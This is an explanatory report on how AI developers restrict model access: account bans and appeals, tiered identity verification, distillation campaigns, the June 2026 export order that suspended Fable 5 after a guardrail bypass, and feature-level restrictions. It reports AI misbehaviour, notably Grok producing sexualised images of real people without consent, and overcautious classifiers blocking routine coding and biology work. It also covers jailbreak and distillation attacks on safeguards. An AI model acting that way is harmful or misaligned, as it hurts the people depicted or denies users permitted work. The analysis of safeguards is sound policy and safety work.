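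User identifiers affect how many people lose access. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer whose suspicious activity passes certain thresholds can lose access to the models OpenAI considers most capable of hacking. If the customer doesn't send identifiers for its users, OpenAI may cut off the whole organisation. If it does, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after warnings and a review by a person.

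Blocking individual users of an app depends on the app's honesty and its own checks. A blocked user who can open a new account in the app gets a new identifier, and a dishonest app could give one person many identifiers. So the developer still needs to be able to revoke the key for the whole app, and the risk of losing it gives apps a reason to police their users.

### From a warning to a ban

Providers usually warn a customer before they end its access. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes this process for GPT-5, an older model. OpenAI sorts requests by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly reaches the high thresholds gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. A week is reasonable for an app that needs to find a few misbehaving users, but far too long if the organisation itself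 is the attacker.

OpenAI can act faster on its cyber models, suspending a customer's access for seven days while it reviews the activity. A customer who believes the suspension is a mistake can ask for access back sooner. For customers whose agreements say OpenAI won't retain their data, it also blocks individual suspicious requests, sometimes partway through an answer.

OpenAI can warn users, suspend their accounts temporarily or close them permanently, and it lets users appeal against all three. Someone whose harmless requests keep failing can click a thumbs-down button, but OpenAI warns that this doesn't immediately lift checks on the account. Anthropic can also warn customers, and can throttle, suspend or terminate their access. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, people whose personal accounts it has banned for breaking its usage policy can no longer use the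 model but can still log in to export their data, including old conversations.

Anthropic publishes how often it bans accounts, most recently in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). No AI Lockout, a campaign site for people who have lost access to AI accounts, reproduces the company's appeal figures for the previous half-year.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
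| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold, and the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously. The figures don't show how many bans were wrong, because fewer than 4 per cent of the banned accounts appealed. If the other bans had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, there would have been about 1.2 million wrongful bans in six months. The real number is probably much lower, since people who create fake accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal.

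### Giving verified users more

Tiered access withholds a dangerous capability from everyone until they prove who they are, so a banned user can't get it back just by opening a new account.

*OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* (Gülen, 2025) reported an early identity check. OpenAI planned to require a government-issued ID from organisations that wanted certain future models. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, so someone who wanted to verify 1,000 organisations within that period would need 1,000 IDs.

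OpenAI's checks for cybersecurity work go further. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two tiers, Blue and Red, in Daybreak, the company's programme for people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the company had just delayed GPT-6 Astra because the model showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests. By November, OpenAI offered its models as follows.

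| Model | Ordinary customers | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access with separate approval |

An individual who wants Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, verify their identity, and sign in with a physical security key. Organisations may have to describe their security work and what they want the model for. OpenAI itself decides whom to approve, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Approved customers still get standard safeguards until they switch Daybreak on, and they aren't allowed to resell the access or build it into products for others.

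Some of these rules address stolen keys. GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests only from internet addresses on an approved list, so a thief who copied a key to another computer could not use it there. Such a key would have been much less useful to the ShinyHunters affiliates.

However, verification covers only the customer. Daybreak customers promise to test only systems that they own or have permission to test, but a verified security firm could still attack someone else's. OpenAI therefore tells customers whose agents can take sensitive actions to check each proposed action against the approved scope before the agent carries it out. OpenAI also monitors the traffic, but it relies mostly on customers to check the target.

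### One model under two names

Anthropic sells one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* introduced Mythos 5 as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, which it runs with the US government. Anthropic kept the arrangement for versions 5.1 and 5.2, although US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5 in June 2026.

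This makes it easy to restrict a customer without cutting it off. Anthropic could withdraw a firm's permission to use Mythos and leave it with Fable, without retraining either model. Most of the firm's work might be barely affected. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent on a test of scientific research tasks, against 75.3 per cent for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. These scores are averages, so the effect on a virologist's work could be much larger than the gap suggests.

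The drawback is that anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards can use the abilities that Anthropic reserves for Mythos customers. OpenAI has the same problem with Astra, which is one model with different refusals for different customers. The problem is smaller with GPT-6 Cyber because it is a separate model. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* quotes a statement in which OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. Someone who got past Astra's safeguards would still not have the stronger model.

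Anthropic also vets users itself. Security teams apply through its Cyber Verification Program, and biologists apply through a separate life sciences programme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains that the cyber programme moved from one level of access to three in October 2026 and is closed to people on the free plan. Customers who reach Claude through Microsoft's cloud service have to link their Microsoft account to Anthropic's verification portal, according to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*. Users of other companies' coding tools can apply only if the tool supports the programme. After admitting Mythos customers, Anthropic by default keeps their data for 30 days to look for misuse.

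### Who the tiers leave out

Many defenders have run into high refusal rates on the leading models, Axios reported when OpenAI introduced the new tiers. Daybreak has helped some of them, and OpenAI says thousands of security professionals are taking part. But individuals can't apply for Red, so a skilled researcher working alone will generally get Astra with the same safeguards as the general public. Some researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The objection seems fair, because the limits affect only people who use OpenAI's models, including researchers who follow the rules.

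The case for making biologists go through verification is stronger. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to study and redesign toxins that could become either medicines or weapons. Its biology classifier let most of the work through, as intended, because Anthropic had built it to keep known biological weapons away from novices. A stricter classifier would have blocked people developing painkillers. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such technical work, and that the most advanced biology capabilities can safely be offered only to trusted users.

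Users whom a developer keeps out of the top tier may use weaker models instead. In another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher in a country where it doesn't offer Claude was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher did all of it on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mainly clerical help with study design and data analysis. The restrictions didn't stop the research, but by Anthropic's account they kept Claude's contribution small.

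### Bans and the distillation campaigns

Rival AI companies have posed the hardest test of user restrictions so far. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to do it with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

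The problem had grown by September, when Anthropic reported new campaigns. Its totals for five companies add up to about 190 million exchanges, of which it attributed over 151 million, made between May and July, to Alibaba. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The counts and attributions are Anthropic's own, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

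Rate limits would not have prevented this. At 72,000 requests a day per account, 31 accounts could complete 200 million exchanges in three months. The companies used far more accounts, which kept the traffic on each one low.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million in a day | Over 3,500 | About 850 |
| Z.ai, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
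| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

To halve Moonshot's traffic, a daily cap would have to limit each account to about three requests, which would make Claude useless to everyone else. Moonshot's requests also looked like those of ordinary people because many of them came from ordinary people. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot passed its customers' questions to Claude without telling them, showed them Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

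Anthropic therefore relied on finding and banning accounts. How much good that does depends on how long an account survives and how long it takes to replace. If an account lasts L days on average and a replacement takes R days, the campaign keeps this share of its traffic:

share remaining = L / (L + R)

If each account lasts 20 days and takes two days to replace, the campaign keeps 91 per cent of its traffic. If the developer finds accounts in two days instead of 20, the share falls to 50 per cent. Identity checks that instead lengthened the replacement time to 20 days would have the same effect. But if the attacker has spare accounts ready, replacement takes almost no time, and bans achieve almost nothing until the spares run out.

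When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool it already had. A much smaller operator, whose platform gave life scientists in unsupported countries access to Claude, was back within days after Anthropic banned its accounts in May 2026. The platform's users could still reach Claude through partners with agreements not to retain data.

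Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can ban those accounts together. When it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can also demand proof of identity, and it bans accounts that don't provide it. That raises R, but only for accounts that already look suspicious. Ansari points out that an AI service's customers are harder to check than customers who rent computers to train a model, because the service receives huge numbers of small, automated requests.

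Other measures work even when Anthropic hasn't found the account. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning, which makes its answers less useful for training a rival. Anthropic also strengthened Fable's cyber safeguards, and it reports that these blocked Z.ai's attempts to copy the model's hacking skills and that Z.ai then gave up. Z.ai's staff turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker.

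In November 2026, anonymous sources said that these measures had slowed the Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, reported that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship. One person familiar with the matter blamed part of the delay on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Another said that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, and that the company had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead.

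A new American restriction on renting overseas computing power also threatened both companies' schedules, but it took effect only on 19 November, so it probably explains little of the earlier delay. Moonshot had earlier denied that its Kimi K3 model owed its performance to distillation. The story also doesn't separate the effect of bans from the effect of other safeguards. If the source is right about Moonshot's move to Google and Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have been more successful at protecting their own models than at stopping distillation overall.

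## The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could ban the distillation accounts once it had found them, but it couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, a far larger group, so it switched off both models for everyone. The public went without Fable 5 for about 18 days.

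### From launch to withdrawal in four days

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past some of the safeguards that separate Fable from Mythos. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with the White House, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which drew on reporting by Politico. Senior officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

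*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) gives an Anthropic source's account of that Friday. The government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The deadline passed, and at 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By about 10 pm, users had lost access to Fable.

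The restriction took effect a little over four and a half hours after the letter. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Anthropic called the order a recall, but the company only suspended the two models, since it kept the weights and later brought both back.

### How the order worked

Under US export controls, the Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. The department can impose this requirement on a single company with an "is-informed" letter, which is private and takes effect without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China.

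Lutnick's letter was much broader. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes its central sentence, which required Anthropic, until further notice, to get an individual licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply. Anthropic's public summary mentioned only foreign nationals, but under the letter's wording the company would seem to need a licence to supply Fable to an American abroad too.

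The order applied to people inside the United States through a rule on "deemed exports". When a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the US, that counts as an export to the person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. US citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. A French engineer at Anthropic could therefore keep working on the models with a green card, but not on a temporary visa.

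Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation covering items that might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. The second ground does not easily justify an order that also covered people with no apparent connection to those services, such as a nurse in Canada.

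The harder legal question is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that export controls don't cover remote use of cloud software if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that Commerce needs new authority to regulate it.

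Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user receives only answers, not the weights or source code. It predicts that Commerce will reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by distillation. But the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a model's answers one.

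In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework "facially plausible". The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might cover some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack. The weights fit the definition best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign staff and hardly any customers. Harvard Law Review objects to the theory about answers because Lutnick's letter named the models and didn't mention individual answers.

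No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. A developer that received a similar letter would face the same uncertainty, with penalties if it guessed wrong.

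### Why Anthropic could not pick out foreign nationals

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended all users because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The company did have information such as internet addresses and payment details, but these show where a connection comes from and which bank issued a card, not the user's nationality.

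| Customer | Connection | Card | Needed a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German student in Boston on a student visa | US | US | Yes |
| Nigerian citizen in Houston with a green card | US | US | No |
| American citizen retired in Lisbon | Portugal | US | Apparently, because of the destination |

Anthropic's records don't distinguish the first two, and a passport check wouldn't either, because both hold foreign passports. Anthropic would have needed proof of citizenship or permanent residence from everyone in the United States. Proof of age doesn't establish nationality, so the age check Anthropic was introducing at about this time wouldn't have been enough, though Gizmodo reported that it had prompted speculation about a way round the ban.

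The number of users made this worse, since Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Checking just one million of them between the letter's arrival and 10 pm that Friday would have meant about 60 checks a second, even if everyone had their documents ready.

Anthropic often can't see who uses a business customer's app, and the customer may not know its users' nationalities either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns customers that a foreign employee might reach a controlled model through an internal tool or an agent that passes on requests. A company that told its foreign staff not to open Claude could still have breached the order if they used a sales program that called Fable in the background.

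Anthropic's staff were probably the easiest group to sort, since US employers must check that the people they hire are allowed to work in the country. But Rozenshtein points out that barring foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

The order's penalties also encouraged Anthropic to block too many people, because the company risked punishment for each foreign national it let in but not for shutting out Americans. These practical difficulties are enough to explain the complete shutdown, though Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that it may also have served a political purpose.

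### Was the withdrawal justified?

David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, gave the administration's account the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he said a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around the guardrails between Fable and Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks said the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the problem. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

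There is a reasonable case for acting before anyone has measured such a danger precisely. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If Fable's safeguards had failed badly, anyone with an account could have used those abilities, and a few days' delay might have given someone time to attack a hospital or a power company.

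Anthropic argued that the safeguards had failed only slightly. It sets Fable's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, so that a trick that gets just past them still unlocks nothing dangerous. The company said that Amazon's technique had reached only this safety margin and had exposed none of Mythos's special abilities. In Anthropic's own tests, many weaker models produced the same results, and Haiku 4.5, one of its least capable models, reproduced the most serious result in Amazon's report.

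If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable achieved very little, because an attacker could have obtained the same help from Opus 4.8, which stayed online, or from other companies' models. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on those models.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a "narrow potential jailbreak" shouldn't cause the recall of a widely used model. It said that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. This is a good argument against withdrawing a model over just any bypass. But Sacks claimed that this bypass was serious enough to make a cyberweapon work, so the argument answers him only if Anthropic is also right about what the bypass could do.

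Outsiders have little independent evidence on that. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department testing body, tested the safeguards before and after the fix and found both versions extraordinarily strong. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the centre's job, S&P Global (2026) reported. His account and Anthropic's don't necessarily conflict, because the researchers could have found the safeguards strong overall and still considered this weakness serious.

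Others doubted that the bypass was the whole reason. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling the company out. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with the company.

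### The argument over procedure

The two sides disagreed more about how the government should stop a model than about whether it should ever be able to. Amodei had called for the government to have that power in an essay days before the letter, and Anthropic repeated the call while complying with the order. It wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence of the bypass.

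The order also came ten days after President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for testing models before release. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had relied on, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, what would persuade him to lift the order, and who would decide. They also asked whether he had followed the 2018 act's consultation process for controls on emerging technologies.

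Kessler told the House committee that an is-informed letter doesn't necessarily get the multi-department review that a licence application gets. That makes the letter quick, which matters if a dangerous bypass is spreading. It also means that nobody outside Commerce has to agree that the danger is real or that the restriction suits it. A statute could let officials suspend a model at once, then require them to show their evidence to a court or review panel within a few days.

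Such a review might have questioned why the order concerned nationality at all. The danger Sacks described was a capability that had escaped its safeguards, and a bypass works for anyone who knows it, including an American criminal. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, suggests that the government probably targeted foreign nationals because export control was the only legal tool immediately available.

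### How access returned

Anthropic took the models away in one evening and restored them in stages over more than two weeks.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Commerce allowed Mythos 5 for approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services |
| Soon after | AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry customers regained Fable 5 |

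The first group contained over 100 companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick's second letter exempted the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. This removed the problem that had caused the shutdown, because Anthropic now only had to know that an account belonged to an approved organisation, such as a power company, and not whether the engineer using it was Canadian.

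The exemption didn't mention Fable, so for four days that Canadian engineer could use Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, while Fable still required a licence. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos access to its other partners in the US and abroad.

Before releasing Fable again, Anthropic also trained a classifier that, by its own measurements, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. If 1 per cent of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, somebody who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

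When the new classifier blocked a request, Anthropic notified the user and sent the request to Opus 4.8. The classifier targets cybersecurity work, but it also misclassified and blocked some ordinary coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints within days that coding had become more restricted and that the model was refusing basic biology questions. Anthropic acknowledged the effect on routine coding and promised to improve the classifier. It gave no figure for how many harmless requests the classifier diverted, so it is hard to judge how much the fix affected programmers.

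Anthropic described its wider commitments in four parts:

- It will give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help test them.
- It will investigate serious bypasses and patterns of misuse quickly, tell the relevant officials, and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
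- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but didn't elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). So most of what the public knows about the terms comes from Anthropic, and it is unclear what would happen if the company broke them.

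Anthropic is also drafting a scale for rating bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would measure how much capability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily others could find the technique. Presumably, in June Anthropic would have scored Amazon's discovery low on added capability and Sacks would have scored it high. A shared scale wouldn't have made them agree, but it would have made clear that they needed to try the same task on weaker models.

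### A test for targeted orders

None of these commitments would help Anthropic obey another order about nationality. Before issuing any targeted order, a regulator should ask whether the company receiving it can distinguish the target group from other users by the deadline. The answers below are estimates, based on Anthropic's existing controls, for an order that arrives at 5 pm and takes effect that evening.

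| Order | What Anthropic must know | Could it comply that evening? |
|---|---|---|
| Block 50 named companies | Which accounts they hold | Mostly, though some may use resellers |
| Block connections from abroad | Where each connection comes from | Mostly, though some people disguise their location |
| Allow only 100 named organisations | Which accounts they hold | Probably |
| Send all programming requests to Opus 4.8 | What each request is about | Possibly, with many mistakes |
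| Block all foreign nationals | Every user's citizenship or residence status | No |

An order restricting only programming requests would have suited the danger best, and would have let people keep using the model for other work. Anthropic had restricted biology requests in a similar way when it launched Fable. Lutnick's letter ruled out this approach because it required a licence for the whole model, however much Anthropic restricted it.

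The test also has to cover copies that other companies run, such as those on Bedrock, because those companies may hold different records about their users.

If the company can't identify the group in time, a longer deadline may not solve the problem. With two weeks' notice, Anthropic might have collected declarations from its business customers about their staff, but everyone could still have used the bypass during that time. The regulator could instead suspend the model immediately and name the organisations that may keep using it. Commerce did roughly this for Mythos on 26 June. If it had attached the list to its first letter, the companies defending power grids and banks might not have lost the model for two weeks.

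## Switching off features, tools and modalities

A developer that can't tell dangerous users from harmless ones can remove the dangerous ability for everyone and leave the rest of the model running. It might switch off web search, block one kind of picture, or remove a whole modality (a form of input or output, such as images or voice). These restrictions vary greatly in strength, depending mostly on whether they require a dangerous request to be recognised first.

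### How strong each restriction is

Removing a tool is the strongest option. Suppose the Lisbon traveller asks about next week's weather. The model can't open a web page itself, so it writes a search request, and the developer's server runs the search and adds the results to the conversation. If the server stops running searches, the model can't reach the web through that tool, whatever the user or the model writes. The developer can also stop the server from running code, though the model can still write programs. Many chatbots pass requests for pictures to a separate image generator, and the developer can cut that connection too.

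When removing a feature fails, it is usually because the model has another way to do the same thing. A model without a search tool may still be able to run code that downloads a web page. A chatbot without an image generator can write SVG, a text format that browsers turn into drawings, although SVG works much better for diagrams than for fake photographs. A removal that worked can also look like a failure, because a model without search may invent a forecast and present it as something it found.

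A classifier has to classify every request or answer, so it will get some wrong. It typically gives each one a score and blocks those above a threshold. Suppose users send 100,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are prohibited, and the classifier catches 95 per cent of the prohibited requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the others. It lets 50 prohibited requests through and blocks 990 harmless ones, so more than half of its blocks are mistakes. Lowering the threshold would stop some of the 50 but block more harmless requests. Users will find that the classifier misses some requests that are worded unusually or fall just outside the category the developer had in mind.

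Training or instructing the model to refuse is the weakest option, because the ability stays in the model. The model generates refusals the same way it generates other answers, so a small change in wording can change the result. A typical sign of failure is that a user gets a refusal, asks again in a new conversation and gets the answer. Retraining can also remove the refusals.

### Grok's image editing

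Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. People can write to Grok's account on X and get a public reply, or use Grok privately on X, on its website or in its app. On about 29 December 2025, xAI began letting people use Grok to edit any photo they found on X, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026). Two days later, Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests for Grok to undress other people in photos surged.

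Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's X account in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They used AI models to label 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the total were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also included sexualised images of men and children, and estimated about 3 million over 11 days. It found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 images, and from this estimated that there were 23,000 in total.

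Musk said on 3 January that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, found that plain requests were enough to get such images from Grok. Punishing users would have been a reasonable response to a few offenders, but at thousands of images an hour, the problem was what Grok would generate for anyone who asked.

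The companies then added restrictions one at a time. The table follows their own descriptions.

| Date in January | Restriction | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 | Filter out requests to sexualise minors | Grok on X and the website |
| 8 or 9 | Limit image generation to paying users | Grok's X account |
| 14 | Bar edits showing real people in revealing clothing | Grok's X account |
| 14 | Block pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear where they are illegal | Grok's X account and Grok on X |
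| 20 | Strengthen filters against nudity and edits of existing photos | Grok on X and the website |

The limit to paying users restricted who could use the feature, but not the feature itself. X said the limit would make abusers easier to hold to account, which is plausible because a payment leaves a record. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly. But according to AI Forensics, verified users, who generally pay, had already been making 22 per cent of the images. If they had carried on as before, with the same mix of requests, and nobody had subscribed to regain access, about 44,000 of the 200,000 sexualised images of women a day would have remained. The British prime minister's office complained that X had turned unlawful images into "a premium service", according to The Week's *Why X faces UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes* (2026).

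The payment rule also did not cover other ways of editing images. Kurtenbach (2026) reported on 15 January, in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, that free users could still edit pictures through X's "Edit image" button, Grok's website and Grok's app. By then Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok, and critics were urging app stores to drop it.

### What still got through

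The restrictions on Grok's public account sharply reduced its images of people in minimal clothing. AI Forensics found such people in 53 per cent of the account's images around the new year and in less than 10 per cent on 13 and 14 January. X announced its ban on edits that put people in revealing clothing only late on 14 January, so much of the fall probably came from the payment rule or from unannounced filters.

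Some of the remaining images fell just outside the wording of the announcement. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) described another gap in its title. A filter built around one garment or one group of victims may look effective until someone requests a different garment or targets a different group.

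Grok was much less restricted in private. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked it to make them sexually provocative or humiliating. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable. On 27 and 28 January it complied with 29 of 43. The compliance rate fell from 82 to 67 per cent, but chance could explain the drop in samples this small, and xAI didn't say whether it had changed anything in between.

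The reporters gave identical or nearly identical requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which declined them all. It is therefore hard to blame Grok's results on a technical limit that every developer shares.

Grok described a request as inappropriate in only seven cases. At other times it returned a generic error, didn't answer, or drew a different, apparently invented person, so the reporters couldn't always tell whether a restriction had stopped the image or the service had failed. A developer's engineers could check their logs, but outside testers need clear error messages to tell the two apart.

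Desmarais (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that Grok refused a request from Euronews on 20 January, with a message that xAI had blocked such images. One refusal is weak evidence that the block worked, and so is the message, because the model can generate that text either way. A day earlier, AI Forensics had analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found nudity or sexual activity in the overwhelming majority. This finding shows that explicit output was still available, but it doesn't show how often Grok refused, and some of the material may have been lawful.

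Filters that check only the photo and the request also can't determine whether the person shown agreed to the edit. A classifier could block all edits that undress real people, including those they agreed to, or xAI could require proof of permission.

### A court tests the safeguards

In a letter of 6 March, lawyers for X and xAI categorically denied that Grok could produce intimate images of real people without their consent. Three days later, a Dutch charity used Grok to make a sexualised video from a real person's photograph. PPC Land reports that the companies' lawyers also denied that Grok could produce child sexual abuse material, then admitted in court that they hadn't tried prompts stating an underage age, because such tests would be illegal. The legal obstacle is real, but without those tests their certainty was hard to defend.

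On 26 March the Amsterdam District Court banned the use of Grok to digitally undress people who live in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. It set penalties of €100,000 a day for each of three companies, capped at €10 million per company, and prohibited X from offering Grok at all while the violations continued. According to Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, the court found that X and xAI had failed to show that their measures worked. The companies had listed the filters they had installed, but a simple test still produced a video.

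The order also exposed a weakness in blocking by location. X's block depended on where the person using Grok appeared to be, which a virtual private network (VPN) can disguise, as Storey pointed out in *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue*. But the court was protecting the people in the pictures, and a man in Brazil could edit a photo of a woman in Utrecht without trying to evade the block. Grok doesn't check where the people in photos live, so Offlimits (2026), the charity that brought the case, argues that xAI may no longer offer the function anywhere. Anthropic had much the same trouble identifying foreign nationals in June.

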